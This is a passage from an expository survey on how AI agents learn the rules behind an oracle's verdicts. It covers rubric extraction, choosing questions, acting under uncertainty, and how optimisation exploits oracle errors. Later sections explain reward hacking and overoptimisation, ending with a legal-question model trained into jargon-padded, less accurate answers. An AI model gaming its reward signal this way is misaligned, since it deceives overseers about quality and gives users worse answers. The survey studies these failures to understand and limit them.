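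With this rubric, the small language model Qwen3-8B judged 80.91% of the pairs in the benchmark RewardBench 2 correctly, up from 74.37% without it. With principles from inverse constitutional AI, it judged 79.73% correctly. Over four benchmarks, the two methods averaged 84.60% and 84.45%, while a reward model of the same size, trained on 26 million pairs, averaged 81.98%. Xie and colleagues conclude that preferences can be compressed into very few criteria. However, Qwen3-8B averaged 81.84% with no rubric, so most of the knowledge came from its earlier training, not from the 70 pairs. Another trained reward model averaged 90.93%.

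*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models write poor rubrics because they describe good answers in general, when a useful criterion must separate two answers of similar quality. The method uses 36,591 comparisons. A language model proposes criteria that distinguish the preferred answer from the rejected one, and training gives each criterion a weight. The method then concentrates on pairs that the current criteria get wrong or only barely right. For these pairs, a language model writes plausible but inferior answers, which help reveal missing criteria. The final bank holds about 1,000 criteria, and a small network picks six for each new prompt.

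The method was tested on RubricBench, a set of 1,147 pairs chosen to be difficult. The same judge was right on 55.2% of them without a rubric, 59.0% with rubrics it wrote itself, 82.8% with learned rubrics and 83.1% with rubrics that people had written for each prompt. *C2* (2026) found that self-written rubrics made a trained reward model less accurate. On RubricBench, the largest gap between learned and human rubrics was on safety questions, where the judge was right on 83.8% with learned rubrics and 92.5% with human ones. This is a serious weakness if an agent's prohibitions come from the learned rubric.

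These percentages measure agreement with the benchmarks' labels, but the rubrics came from other sets of comparisons, so the percentages are evidence of correctness more than of fidelity.

### Several rules for the same verdicts

Even a rule that reproduces every known verdict may not be the one behind them. Suppose an oracle condemns taking a stranger's umbrella on a wet day. It allows borrowing a flatmate's spare umbrella with her agreement, and taking one that somebody abandoned in a park. At least three rules fit these verdicts:

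- Never take anything without the consent of whoever owns it.
- Never take what someone will miss.
- Never take from strangers what they still use.

Suppose someone is lying injured in the rain, and the nearest umbrella belongs to a stranger who owns a dozen identical ones, uses whichever is closest, and will never notice that one is missing.

| Case | Oracle's verdict | Consent rule | Missing rule | Stranger rule |
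|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's umbrella, wet day | Wrong | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Flatmate's spare, with agreement | Allowed | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Abandoned umbrella | Allowed | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| One of a stranger's dozen, for an injured person | Unknown | Forbids | Allows | Forbids |

The rules all fit because three facts change together in the judged cases. The stranger's umbrella is taken without consent, will be missed and is in use by a stranger, while none of this is true of the other two. Three yes-or-no facts can combine in eight ways, and the verdicts cover only two. Each of the other six could be judged either way, so 2⁶, or 64, different rules based on these facts alone would fit.

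None of the three rules mentions the injured person, because nobody in the earlier cases needed help. If the oracle allowed the taking, the missing rule would seem to have taken priority, but the oracle might have allowed it because of the injury. A better question would change only one fact.

More data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. On RubricBench, the learned and human rubrics were almost equally accurate, but they favoured different answers on 26.8% of the pairs, and each was right on about half of those. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* likewise reports constitutions with substantially different contents that reproduce the data equally well. Two rules that each match 80% of an oracle's yes-or-no verdicts can disagree with each other on as many as 40% of cases.

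### Whether simplicity picks the right rule

A common reply is that the simplest rule that fits is probably the right one. There are fewer short rules than long ones, so a short rule that fits is less likely to fit by luck. A rule that disagrees with the oracle on 20% of cases has a chance of 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000, of matching it on 50 random cases. If a program tries a thousand short rules that are this inaccurate, probably none will match on all 50, but if it tries a million equally inaccurate longer ones, about 14 will.

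This reasoning assumes that future cases resemble the 50. If none of the 50 involved an emergency, the chosen rule has not been tested on emergencies, however short it is.

It is also unclear which of the three umbrella rules is simplest. The consent rule sounds the most basic because the single word "consent" stands for a great deal, including who may give it and when an agent may presume it. Applying the rule also requires knowing that an abandoned umbrella has no owner whose consent matters. A different vocabulary could make one of the other rules look simpler.

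The experiments give some support to preferring simple rules. The Andersons' program made its rule only as specific as the training cases required, and the rule decided the remaining 14 cases correctly, though the choice of duties had already excluded most rival rules. With a larger judge, Xie and colleagues gained 3.16 percentage points on RewardBench 2 by selecting varied criteria instead of a random set. But when Findeis and colleagues stopped removing duplicate principles, fidelity to the reversed AlpacaEval labels improved. They suggest that repetition helped the model follow principles it would otherwise tend not to follow.

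A developer also cannot assume that a language model will offer the simplest explanation. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) point out that earlier tests of such reasoning did not account for simplicity, and they propose a measure that rewards hypotheses that are both correct and as simple as possible.

Prior knowledge is another way to choose between rules. Most people would excuse taking the umbrella for an injured person, and a language model trained on their writing would probably guess that the oracle does too, though only asking the oracle about the new case would confirm it. The guess is likely to be right if the oracle judges as most people do. On the original AlpacaEval labels, the model did well without any list, but on the reversed ones its own preferences matched only about a third of the verdicts. Prior knowledge is therefore least reliable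 when the oracle is unusual, which is also when a developer most needs to see its rules.

### Weights, exceptions and conflicts

Turning a graded score into a list of criteria discards their relative importance. When Sun and colleagues kept the six selected criteria for each prompt but gave them equal weight, accuracy on RubricBench fell from 82.8% to 64.3%, which removed most of the advantage over rubrics that the judge wrote itself. With equal weights, three criteria about presentation can outweigh two about whether the answer is true.

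A developer can keep the weights by writing them next to the criteria. The full method of Sun and colleagues compares answers a and b to a prompt x by adding up

F(x, a, b) = Σ αᵢ(x) · wᵢ · zᵢ(x, a, b)

where zᵢ measures how clearly criterion i favours a over b, wᵢ is that criterion's fixed weight, and αᵢ(x) is its relevance to the prompt. A positive total favours a. People can read the criteria and the fixed weights, but the relevance comes from a neural network, so they can't tell from the list which criteria will count in a new case. The weights make the rubric more accurate, but a person affected by a decision would find it harder to contest than a plain rule.

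Exceptions are harder to write down. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) describes ethical rules as defaults, which tolerate exceptions. The ban on taking a stranger's umbrella might lapse when someone is injured and apply again once an ambulance has arrived. In ordinary logic, new facts never cancel a conclusion, so such rules need a non-monotonic logic, in which they can. A learned oracle can respond to an exception that nobody has stated, because any detail in the description can change the score. A written rule must state its exceptions, and the methods that extract rules tend to miss rare ones. Inverse constitutional AI, for example, would drop a principle about injured people if it applied to fewer than one pair in ten.

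Principles can also conflict. In one RubricBench example, a user asks for a polite email saying that they have no partners yet and will follow up later. One reply does this in a paragraph, while the other adds unrequested topics such as language practice sessions. The human rubric rewarded completeness and favoured the longer reply, whereas the learned rubric rewarded keeping to the request and correctly favoured the shorter one. Both criteria are sensible, but a list that included both without ranking them would not determine which reply is better.

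*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* therefore treats combining the results into a decision as a separate problem from finding the principles and applying each one to a case. Inverse constitutional AI leaves the combining to the model that reads the list, which may be one reason its lists work much better with some models than with others. Sun and colleagues combine the criteria with a formula, and when they gave the same bank of criteria to four other judges, accuracy stayed between 77.4% and 82.4%.

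The Andersons' rule handles conflict best because it states how much harm or lost benefit justifies challenging a refusal. But it covers only three duties in one kind of dilemma. A rubric with 60 criteria has 1,770 pairs of criteria that might conflict, far more than 70 comparisons could settle.

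## Choosing which questions to put to the oracle

When several rules fit every verdict an agent has seen, only a new verdict can distinguish them. Each new verdict takes a person's time or a model's computing, and the agent would learn nothing from many of them. To learn the rules, an agent can ask questions before it starts work or between actions. This differs from referring a live decision to a person.

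### What each form of question reveals

An agent can ask the oracle whether an action is allowed, which of two actions is better, or how good an action is. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely beforehand. A permission question or a comparison therefore provides at most one bit, while a rating on a five-point scale can provide up to 2.32 bits. A ranking of four actions can provide up to 4.58 bits, because there are 24 possible orders. The ranking settles six pairs but provides less than six bits, since a judge who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C.

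A rating is useful only if the judge applies the same standard each time, and Kaufmann and colleagues point out in their survey that judging one behaviour at a time gives the judge no reference for keeping that standard consistent. They report that comparisons are usually easier to make than ratings, even for a language model, and suffer less from bias and inconsistency. Rankings take more concentration, but a judge who has worked to understand a situation can then give several answers about it. The choice of options also matters. The survey describes a 2015 experiment by Jain and colleagues in which a system learned much more when the judge picked the best of its top five candidates than when the judge picked the best of a random set.

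The number of bits in an answer also doesn't reflect what the answer is about. A comparison doesn't show whether either action is acceptable, so a permission question is more useful to an agent that needs to know what it may do.

### Expected information gain

Suppose the agent considers the three umbrella rules equally likely. The first turns on the owner's consent, the second on whether anyone will miss the umbrella, and the third on whether a stranger still uses it. The agent's uncertainty is the entropy of its beliefs,

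H = −Σ p(r) log₂ p(r)

where p(r) is the probability of rule r. For three equally likely rules this is 1.585 bits, and for an agent that is certain of one rule it is 0. The expected information gain of a question is the present entropy minus the average entropy after the answer,

gain = H − Σ P(y) · H(after y)

where P(y) is the agent's probability of receiving answer y.

The agent asks whether it may take one of a stranger's dozen identical umbrellas, which the stranger will never miss. The second rule allows this and the other two forbid it. A perfect oracle answers "allowed" with probability 1/3, which leaves one rule and an entropy of 0. If it answers "forbidden", two equally likely rules remain and the entropy is 1 bit. The average entropy after the answer is 0.667 bits, so the question gains 0.918 bits. No yes-or-no question can gain more at this stage, because the most even split of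 three rules is one and two. After "forbidden", the agent can ask about taking a flatmate's only umbrella without permission, which the consent rule forbids and the stranger rule allows, and the answer gains a full bit.

If the agent instead asks about taking a stranger's only umbrella on a wet day, all three rules predict "forbidden". The gain is zero because the agent already knows the answer, even though the question may concern a serious wrong.

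Suppose the oracle is right only 90% of the time. The gain is then easier to calculate in an equivalent form, as the entropy of the answer minus the entropy the answer would still have if the agent knew the rule. The agent expects "allowed" with probability 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.1, or 36.7%, which gives an entropy of 0.948 bits. The oracle's errors account for 0.469 bits of this, leaving a gain of about 0.48 bits. With a 10% error rate, the agent therefore loses almost half the information it would get from an error-free oracle. If the answer is "allowed", the second rule's probability rises to 82% rather than 100%.

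A second, independent "allowed" would raise it to 98%. But a trained classifier normally gives the same score to the same description, so the agent learns nothing by repeating the question. The agent has to find a different case that divides the rules in the same way, and the oracle may get both cases wrong for the same reason.

The gain also depends on which rules the agent has thought of. Suppose somebody is lying injured in the rain when the agent asks about the dozen umbrellas. With three rules on the list, the gain from a perfect oracle is still 0.918 bits, but "allowed" would make the agent certain of the second rule even if the answer was due only to the emergency. If the agent adds a fourth rule that requires consent except in emergencies, and all four are equally likely, the case with the injured person splits the rules two against two. It then yields 1 bit, compared with 0.811 bits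 for the same case without the injury, and becomes the best first question.

Calculating the gain exactly is impractical for a large neural network, so developers use substitutes. Kaufmann and colleagues list more than a dozen. One approach, which Christiano's team used in 2017, is to train several reward models and ask about the pairs on which the models disagree most. Others also factor in how different the questions are from one another, how easy they are to answer and what they cost. A substitute that only looks for uncertain answers can fail badly, because the answer is most uncertain when two options are equally good. The judge then picks arbitrarily, and the agent learns nothing from the choice.

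### An experiment with route planning

*MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2025) describes a program that plans car routes and scores each one as a weighted sum of ten features, such as safety, speed and scenery. To learn the weights, a language model first turns the user's description of a good route into a range of plausible weights. The program then shows the user pairs of routes and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to favour the weights that best explain the user's choices. In the experiment, the users were simulated and could not answer when the two routes were too similar on the features they cared about most.

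The simulated users could answer about 64% of randomly chosen pairs, but only 43% of the pairs that the program selected as most uncertain, because the selection formula, as the paper gives it, favours routes that are almost equally good. The formula takes the probability of the less likely answer under each plausible set of weights and averages these probabilities, so a pair scores highest when every set gives both answers equal probability. If half the sets predicted one route with certainty and half the other, the pair would score zero, even though the answer would provide a full bit of information.

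To find easier questions, the program had a language model go through the most uncertain pairs in order and stop at the first one the user could probably answer, judging by the user's earlier comments on difficulty. This filter raised the share of answered questions to 58%, and the program became clearly better at predicting choices between new routes. In a second test, with a simulated household robot, only about a fifth of the selected questions were answerable. The filter added two or three answers over 30 questions and made little difference. The filter also needs a competent language model. Mistral-7B was worse than guessing at recognising which questions users could answer, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was clearly better.

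Even the filtered questions received fewer answers than random ones would have. Mahmud and colleagues tested their selection method with and without the filter, but not against random questions. Their result therefore shows the value of asking answerable questions, but not whether selecting questions is better than asking random ones.

Using the user's opening description reduced the number of questions needed more reliably. After five answers to random pairs, the program predicted between 85% and 88% of choices between routes, depending on the language model, compared with 79% for a method that used only comparisons. With more answers, the comparison-only method nearly caught up. In the household test, however, GPT-4o-mini misread some instructions so badly that the robot's plans scored 3.90 worse than the best plans, compared with 1.40 worse for the method without language. The two methods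 predicted choices about equally well, at 83% and 82%, so prediction accuracy did not reveal the difference in their plans.

### When asking stops paying

An answer can reduce the agent's uncertainty without changing anything it does. Suppose that taking an umbrella from the dozen gains the agent 5 points on its errand and that breaking the true rule loses it 15. If there is a two-in-three chance that the rule forbids taking the umbrella, the expected value of taking it is 5 − 10 = −5 points, so the agent leaves it. A perfect oracle would answer "allowed" one time in three, and the agent would then gain 5 points, so the question is worth about 1.67 points. The agent should ask only if it would lose fewer points than that by asking.

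The question is worth 0.83 points if the oracle is right 90% of the time, but nothing if it is right 70% of the time. In the second case, the probability that taking the umbrella is permitted would be only 54% after the answer "allowed", so the agent would still leave it. The answer carries about 0.11 bits of information, but neither answer would change the decision. For these stakes, a single question is worth something only if the oracle is right more than 80% of the time.

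Asking two questions may be worthwhile even when asking one is not. If the 70% oracle returned "allowed" for two cases that divide the rules in the same way, and its errors were independent, the probability would rise to 73% and taking the umbrella would become worthwhile. An agent that looks only one question ahead can therefore stop too soon. More questions are also justified if the agent expects to face the same choice often. A perfect answer before the first of 100 such choices would be worth about 167 points, compared with 1.67 before the last.

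Most systems use simpler stopping rules. Mahmud and colleagues suggest either asking a fixed number of questions or letting the user decide when to stop. In the second case, the program shows its current predictions with each question so the user can see when it has learned enough.

### Acting while still unsure of the rules

An agent often has to act before it knows which rules apply. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, studied this problem in a simulated world where agents gather apples beside a river that gradually becomes polluted. The agents learn norms by watching one another instead of asking questions. Each considers 68 possible norms, such as a ban on entering someone else's land to reach apples, or a duty for cleaners to clean the river once it is more than 30% polluted. An agent assigns a norm a higher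 probability when that norm helps explain what the others do.

In principle, an agent should act on its whole distribution of beliefs, subtracting from each action's value the penalty for each norm it breaks, multiplied by the probability that the norm is real. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan wanted to avoid averaging over all 2⁶⁸ possible sets of norms. When the penalties add up, the 68 separate probabilities are enough to calculate the expected penalty for a given course of action. Planning is still difficult because some duties take many steps to fulfil.

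They used two shortcuts. In the first, the agent complies with every norm whose probability is above a threshold. In the second, called Thompson sampling, it draws one set of norms at random according to its beliefs, complies with that set for K steps, and then draws again. The two behave very differently on the umbrella rules. The table assumes that exactly one of the three rules is true, each is equally likely, and the agent has the same stakes of 5 and 15 points.

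| Way of acting | Stranger's only umbrella | One of a stranger's dozen | Chance of breaking the true rule in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole distribution | Never takes it | Never takes it | 0% |
| Drawing one rule | Never takes it | Takes it after one draw in three | 22% |
| Threshold of 0.95 for each rule | Takes it | Takes it | 67% |

The threshold does worst because none of the three rules reaches 0.95, so the agent ignores them all. It takes even the stranger's only umbrella, although every rule it considers possible forbids this. A threshold below one third would instead forbid both actions. Acting on the whole distribution is safest here only because of the stakes. A valuable enough task outweighs any penalty, so if the umbrella were worth 12 points instead of 5, the agent would take one from the dozen every time and break the true rule in two cases out of three.

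An agent that draws one rule from its distribution and acts on it will explore. It sometimes takes an umbrella from the dozen, and if someone objects, it learns something. An agent that acts on the whole distribution never takes one, so it doesn't find out whether it could have unless it asks. Asking the oracle can provide the same information as exploring, without the risk of violating a prohibition.

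How long an agent keeps each draw also matters, because an agent with the wrong rules keeps breaking the true ones until it redraws, while redrawing too soon can interrupt a duty halfway. In one experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan had agents draw new norms every 10 steps, although the cleaners' duty allowed 20 steps to clean the river. An agent that is 80% sure of a duty has only a 64% chance of drawing it twice in a row. Agents that lost a duty from their set went back to collecting apples, so newcomers had less to learn from. Prohibitions passed from one generation to the next even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but duties were not reliably passed on even with lifespans of 600 steps. The researchers suggest the frequent redrawing as a possible cause, along with the duties coming up less often.

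Agents that started with no shared norms eventually converged on some by trying out norms and learning from one another's behaviour. Many of these norms served no purpose. An agent that treats other agents' experiments as evidence that a rule already exists can help create that rule.

Observation also produced many false norms when real ones existed. With five norms in force, a newcomer was confident of 83% of them by the end, but only 32% of the norms it was confident of were real. For example, the cleaners never let the river become very dirty, so no one ever moved while it was more than 55% polluted, and newcomers inferred that moving at such times was forbidden. A single permission question could have corrected this.

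### Rare situations and the query budget

So far the agent has been able to ask about any case it likes. If it can ask only about situations it meets, rare ones become a problem. The working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) quantifies this problem. In its setup, an agent meets situations at random, and a fraction α of them are difficult. Two possible worlds differ only in which action is better in the difficult situations. In those situations, the oracle's answers favour one action with probability 1/2 + ε in the first world and 1/2 − ε in the second, and the agent has to work out which world it is in.

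Suppose a flag tells the agent which situations are difficult. It asks one question in each of these and goes with the majority of the answers. Let γ be the loss from acting on the wrong world and η the expected loss the agent is willing to accept. The paper shows that the number of labels T and the number of situations Q that the agent must expect to meet need be no more than

T = ln(γ/η) / (2ε²) and Q = T/α

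With α = 0.01, ε = 0.1 and a tenfold reduction in the loss, T is about 115 and Q about 11,500. The paper calls all 11,500 "queries", but the agent asks a question in only 115 of them. The flag reduces the number of labels by 99% compared with asking every time and sorting out later which answers mattered. The number of encounters stays the same, because the agent still has to wait for difficult situations to arise.

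These figures are conservative. A direct calculation shows that about 40 labels and 4,000 encounters are enough for this reduction. In the paper's variant that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, the average falls to about 27 labels and 2,700 encounters, but the factor of 1/α remains. According to the paper's lower bound, no method can guarantee a tenfold reduction with fewer than about 1,130 encounters.

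Gaikwad assumes that the oracle's answers in ordinary situations are coin tosses, which is odd because a trained oracle would probably do best where it has seen the most examples. The lower bound doesn't depend on this assumption, because it only requires that ordinary answers be the same in both worlds, and accurate answers would be too. But the assumption matters if the flag makes mistakes. Suppose the flag catches 80% of difficult situations and wrongly marks 5% of ordinary ones. Only 14% of the marked situations would then be difficult, so coin tosses would far outnumber useful answers. By the same formula, the agent would need about 5,900 labels and more than 100,000 encounters. The paper's own result for an imperfect flag accounts only for the difficult situations that the flag misses, which suggests a much smaller increase, to about 14,400 encounters.

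The definition of the oracle's bias is a more serious problem. The paper says the oracle favours the better action with probability 1/2 + ε in one world and 1/2 − ε in the other. Since the better action also changes between the worlds, the agent would see the same answers in both and could never tell the worlds apart. The proofs work only if the answers the agent sees differ between the worlds, as in the version above, where the oracle favours the better action in both. An agent needs a reference oracle to discover that an oracle is consistently wrong, because it cannot tell from that oracle's answers alone. The working paper also outlines a simulation but reports no results from it.

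An agent doesn't have to wait for a rare situation to occur if it can describe one to the oracle. A moral classifier or a language model will judge invented cases just as it does real ones, and Kaufmann and colleagues describe agents that generate behaviour just to ask about it. But someone or something has to think of the rare situation first. The oracle was probably trained on few similar examples, so its answer deserves less trust than usual.

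### Several imperfect sources

Asking several oracles the same question can reduce random error, but it doesn't remove errors they share. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, work out how much it helps. In their setting, an agent acts over K episodes, and after each one M sources each give a preference between its behaviour and that of a fixed reference policy. Each source's probability of preferring the agent may differ from an ideal oracle's, but these differences total at most ω over all the episodes. The agent's regret is its total shortfall from the best policy, measured by how often the ideal oracle would prefer each to the reference policy.

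If the agent already knows how its environment responds to its actions, the regret of their method grows in proportion to

√(K/M) + ω

apart from logarithmic factors and a factor for the complexity of the problem. Over 10,000 episodes, the first term is 100 with one source, 50 with four and 10 with a hundred. If ω is 50, the second term stays at 50 however many sources the agent consults. Going from four sources to a hundred therefore cuts the total only from 100 to 60.

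No method can avoid the second term in the worst case. Suppose the ideal oracle prefers one action to the reference with probability 1/2 + ω/K and another action with probability 1/2. A source can hide this difference by shifting its answers by ω/K in each episode, which stays within its limit. If all the sources do this, the agent cannot tell which action is better, and it loses ω/K every time it chooses the wrong one.

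An agent that ignores the bias and averages all the answers can do much worse, with regret of order ω√K, which in this example is 5,000 out of a possible 10,000. The method of Shi and colleagues avoids this by giving less weight to episodes in which its estimates are uncertain, so that a few biased answers cannot distort them much. However, the developer must set an upper limit on ω in advance, and if the true value is higher, the guarantee no longer holds. When the agent must also learn how its environment works, the regret has another term that more sources don't reduce, because each episode provides only one observation of the environment, however many sources judge it. These results are all theoretical and describe how regret grows, not how large it would be in a real system.

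A low total can also hide rare errors. Suppose a source is accurate except in the 1% of situations that are difficult, where it prefers the agent's behaviour with a probability 0.2 too high. Over 10,000 episodes, its deviations add up to only 20, much less than the 100 that comes from random error with a single source, even if mistakes do the most harm in those situations. If the agent's policy changes so that half its episodes involve difficult situations, the same flaw adds up to 1,000.

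## How searching for high scores finds the oracle's errors

When an agent searches for behaviours that the oracle scores highly, it finds some that are good and some that the oracle overrates. A harder search finds more of both. An oracle that is accurate on typical behaviour may therefore be much less accurate on the behaviour the agent finally chooses.

### Two ways to sample behaviour with a score

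The simplest search is best-of-n. The agent draws n candidate behaviours from its base policy, the policy it had before the oracle influenced it, and takes the one with the highest score. The file agent's base policy deletes the photographs 60% of the time and archives them 40% of the time, and the oracle scores archiving higher. With two draws, the agent deletes only if both draws are deletions, so its chance of deleting falls to 36% and its chance of archiving rises to 64%.

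The agent can instead reweight its base policy:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here π₀(y) is the base policy's probability for behaviour y, r(y) is the score, and ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. A smaller β gives the score more influence. With scores of 2 for archiving and 1 for deleting, a β of 1 raises the chance of archiving to 64%, and a β of 0.25 raises it to 97%. Unlike best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores, reweighting also depends on how far apart they are.

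A language model can write too many answers to reweight each one, so developers approximate the formula with reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual training objective as the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the base policy. The reweighted policy is the exact solution to this objective.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

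KL = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π₀(y))

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Raising the file agent's chance of archiving from 40% to 64% produces a divergence of 0.12 nats from its original behavior, and making it archive every time produces 0.92 nats.

For best-of-n, the divergence doesn't depend on the oracle at all, as long as no two candidates tie. Suppose we rank everything the base policy might do by score, on a scale from 0 to 1. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale, while the best of n draws lands at point u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The average logarithm of that density is

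KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to about 3.6 nats for 100 draws and 8.2 for 10,000. Ties lower the value, so the file agent's two draws come to 0.12 nats instead of the formula's 0.19.

### The selection effect

Suppose each candidate's true value and the oracle's error about it are independent, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is their sum. The oracle is unbiased because its errors average zero.

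The sum of true value and error has a standard deviation of √2, and the highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the best of 100 candidates scores about 3.55. Value and error have the same spread, so on average each contributes half of that score, or 1.77. The oracle therefore overrates the winner by 1.77 on average, even if it has no bias across the 100 candidates, because the agent picked the winner partly for its error. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder at an auction is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

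The search was still worthwhile. A random candidate has an average true value of 0, and even a perfect oracle would have reached only 2.51. The best of 10,000 candidates scores about 5.45 and has an average true value of 2.72. With errors like these, searching more keeps raising the true value, but it also widens the gap between score and true value.

That gap matters most to an agent that compares scores with a fixed threshold. If the agent may act only when a behaviour is worth at least 2, the winner passes with a score of 3.55 although its expected value is 1.77. Halving every score would correct this without changing which candidate wins, but choosing that correction requires calibration, because it depends on how large the oracle's errors are.

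### Errors with heavier tails

Large errors are extremely rare under a standard normal distribution, where only one in 10,000 exceeds 3.7. They are far more common under heavy-tailed distributions, whose extremes become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. For example, under Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, one error in 10,000 exceeds 22.

The table shows the most likely true value behind a given score when true values are standard normal, for both kinds of error.

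| Score | True value with normal errors | True value with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.2 |

If the oracle's errors are normally distributed, a score of 10 most likely comes from a true value of 5 and an error of 5. If the errors are heavy-tailed, an error of almost 10 is far more likely than a true value of 5, so nearly all of the score is error. The best of 100 candidates then typically scores between 5 and 6, and the best of 10,000 usually scores over 20. An agent that searches more candidates therefore tends to choose a worse behaviour, almost entirely because the oracle overrates it.

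Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty doesn't solve this problem. When the error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high score while being no more useful than the base policy. With the same t-distribution, for example, about one behaviour in a trillion has an error above 10,000. A policy that chooses from these behaviours 1% of the time, and otherwise follows the base policy, raises its average score by at least 100, but its average true value doesn't change. The KL divergence is only 0.22 nats, because it grows with the logarithm of how rare the behaviours are and the policy chooses them only 1% of the time. If the errors were normal, the same shift would raise the average score by less than 0.1.

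When the errors are light-tailed, Kwa and colleagues find that loosening the penalty instead leads to policies with arbitrarily high true value. They measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light tails, so the failure caused by heavy-tailed errors is more a concern for future oracles than for current ones. But heavy tails are common elsewhere, and a test on ordinary behaviour would rarely include an error that occurs once in a trillion cases.

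### How true reward rises and falls

As the policy moves away from its starting point, true reward often rises at first and then falls, even while the oracle's score keeps rising. This later stage is called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed reward model in place of human annotators and trained smaller reward models on its preferences, so they could use the fixed model to measure any policy's true reward.

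They fitted the results of reinforcement learning with the curve

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b depend on the size of the learned oracle and the amount of training data. True reward peaks where log d = a/b − 1 and is back at its starting level when d is e times larger, which means 7.4 times the divergence. If the peak is at 10 nats, the formula implies that the whole gain is gone by 74.

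Some training methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly to fit the comparisons, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same curve fits their results, with GPT-4's verdicts standing in for true reward.

The independent normal errors in the earlier example cannot explain why the true value falls, because in that example it only rises. Heavy-tailed errors could, but Kwa and colleagues found little sign of them. A more likely cause is that the errors depend on the behaviour. Wang and colleagues argue that strong optimisation pushes a policy towards outputs that were scarce in the oracle's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. The oracle then consistently scores a whole class of behaviour wrongly, and the policy can move towards that class.

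### How much searching the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of training data but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of all possible behaviours are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a share p of them relevant. The agent has M comparisons and may move at most K nats from its base policy. Its average gain in true reward is then at most

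σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The two parts of the minimum are proved separately. For the budget part, a standard relative-entropy inequality bounds the gain by K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t, and minimising over t gives σ√(2K). For the data part, M comparisons involve at most 2M behaviours, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons provide no information about behaviours they don't include, so the agent can at best pick the top one of those 2pM. The maximum of 2pM normal values grows only with the square root of the logarithm of 2pM.

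If pM = 10,000, the data support about 9.9 nats and a gain of at most 4.45σ. Ten times as much data supports 12.2 nats and raises the limit on the gain by 11%, to 4.94σ. In best-of-n sampling, 9.9 nats corresponds to about 54,000 draws, and 12.2 nats to about ten times as many. The useful number of draws therefore grows in proportion to the data, but the maximum gain grows very little.

No learned oracle can beat this ceiling under these assumptions. The gain an agent can be sure of reaching is lower. The paper constructs comparisons that allow a gain close to σ√(2·min{K, log(p√(2M))}) once the numbers are large. If every behaviour is relevant to every prompt and M is 10,000, extra search stops increasing this gain at about 5 nats, or 380 draws. The two formulas differ by a factor of only about √2 in the gain, but by more than 100 in how many candidates a developer should draw.

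The theory also proves that true reward plateaus rather than falls as the search continues. In the proof, the oracle scores each behaviour by its expected true reward given the comparisons. The chosen behaviour's expected score then equals its expected true reward, so extra searching cannot lower the expected true reward. Over-optimisation must come from the ways a trained network departs from this ideal.

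Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of data, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the reference oracle. They trained learned oracles of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of the reference oracle's preferences. For each learned oracle, they took 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, tried best-of-n for values of n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average true reward. A curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks when the preferences were noise-free, and about 95% to 96% when they were noisy. Reweighting the base policy gave nearly the same results as best-of-n.

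The tests show clearly that returns to data diminish fast. With the smallest oracle, a curve proportional to M accounted for only 57% of the variation, and one proportional to √M for 80%. The exact law is less clear. With the same oracle, log M accounted for 99.0% of the variation and √(log M) for 99.2%, while with noisy preferences log M did slightly better. Because a and b were free parameters, the fits also don't test the size of the gain that the theory predicts. The number of prompts rose with the number of comparisons, from two prompts at 600 comparisons to 1,000 at 300,000, so some of the benefit may come from more varied prompts.

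A developer would most like to know where true reward starts to fall. The paper plots true reward against n for four amounts of data, but it doesn't state where each curve peaks, and its search stopped at 8,192 draws, or 8.0 nats. A developer therefore still has to find that point by checking against a reference oracle. The theory also assumes that the choice of pairs to compare didn't depend on the answers, so it doesn't cover an agent that picks its questions as it learns, as in the previous section.

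### What policies find to exploit

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a language model on legal questions, using a score that ignored correctness and rewarded citations, legal jargon and length relative to the model's ordinary answers. The prompt asked for a yes or no on the last line, but training reduced the share of responses with a properly formatted answer from 90% to 10.9%. As a result, accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50%, which is chance, to 7.2%. The average response grew from 107 words to 193.

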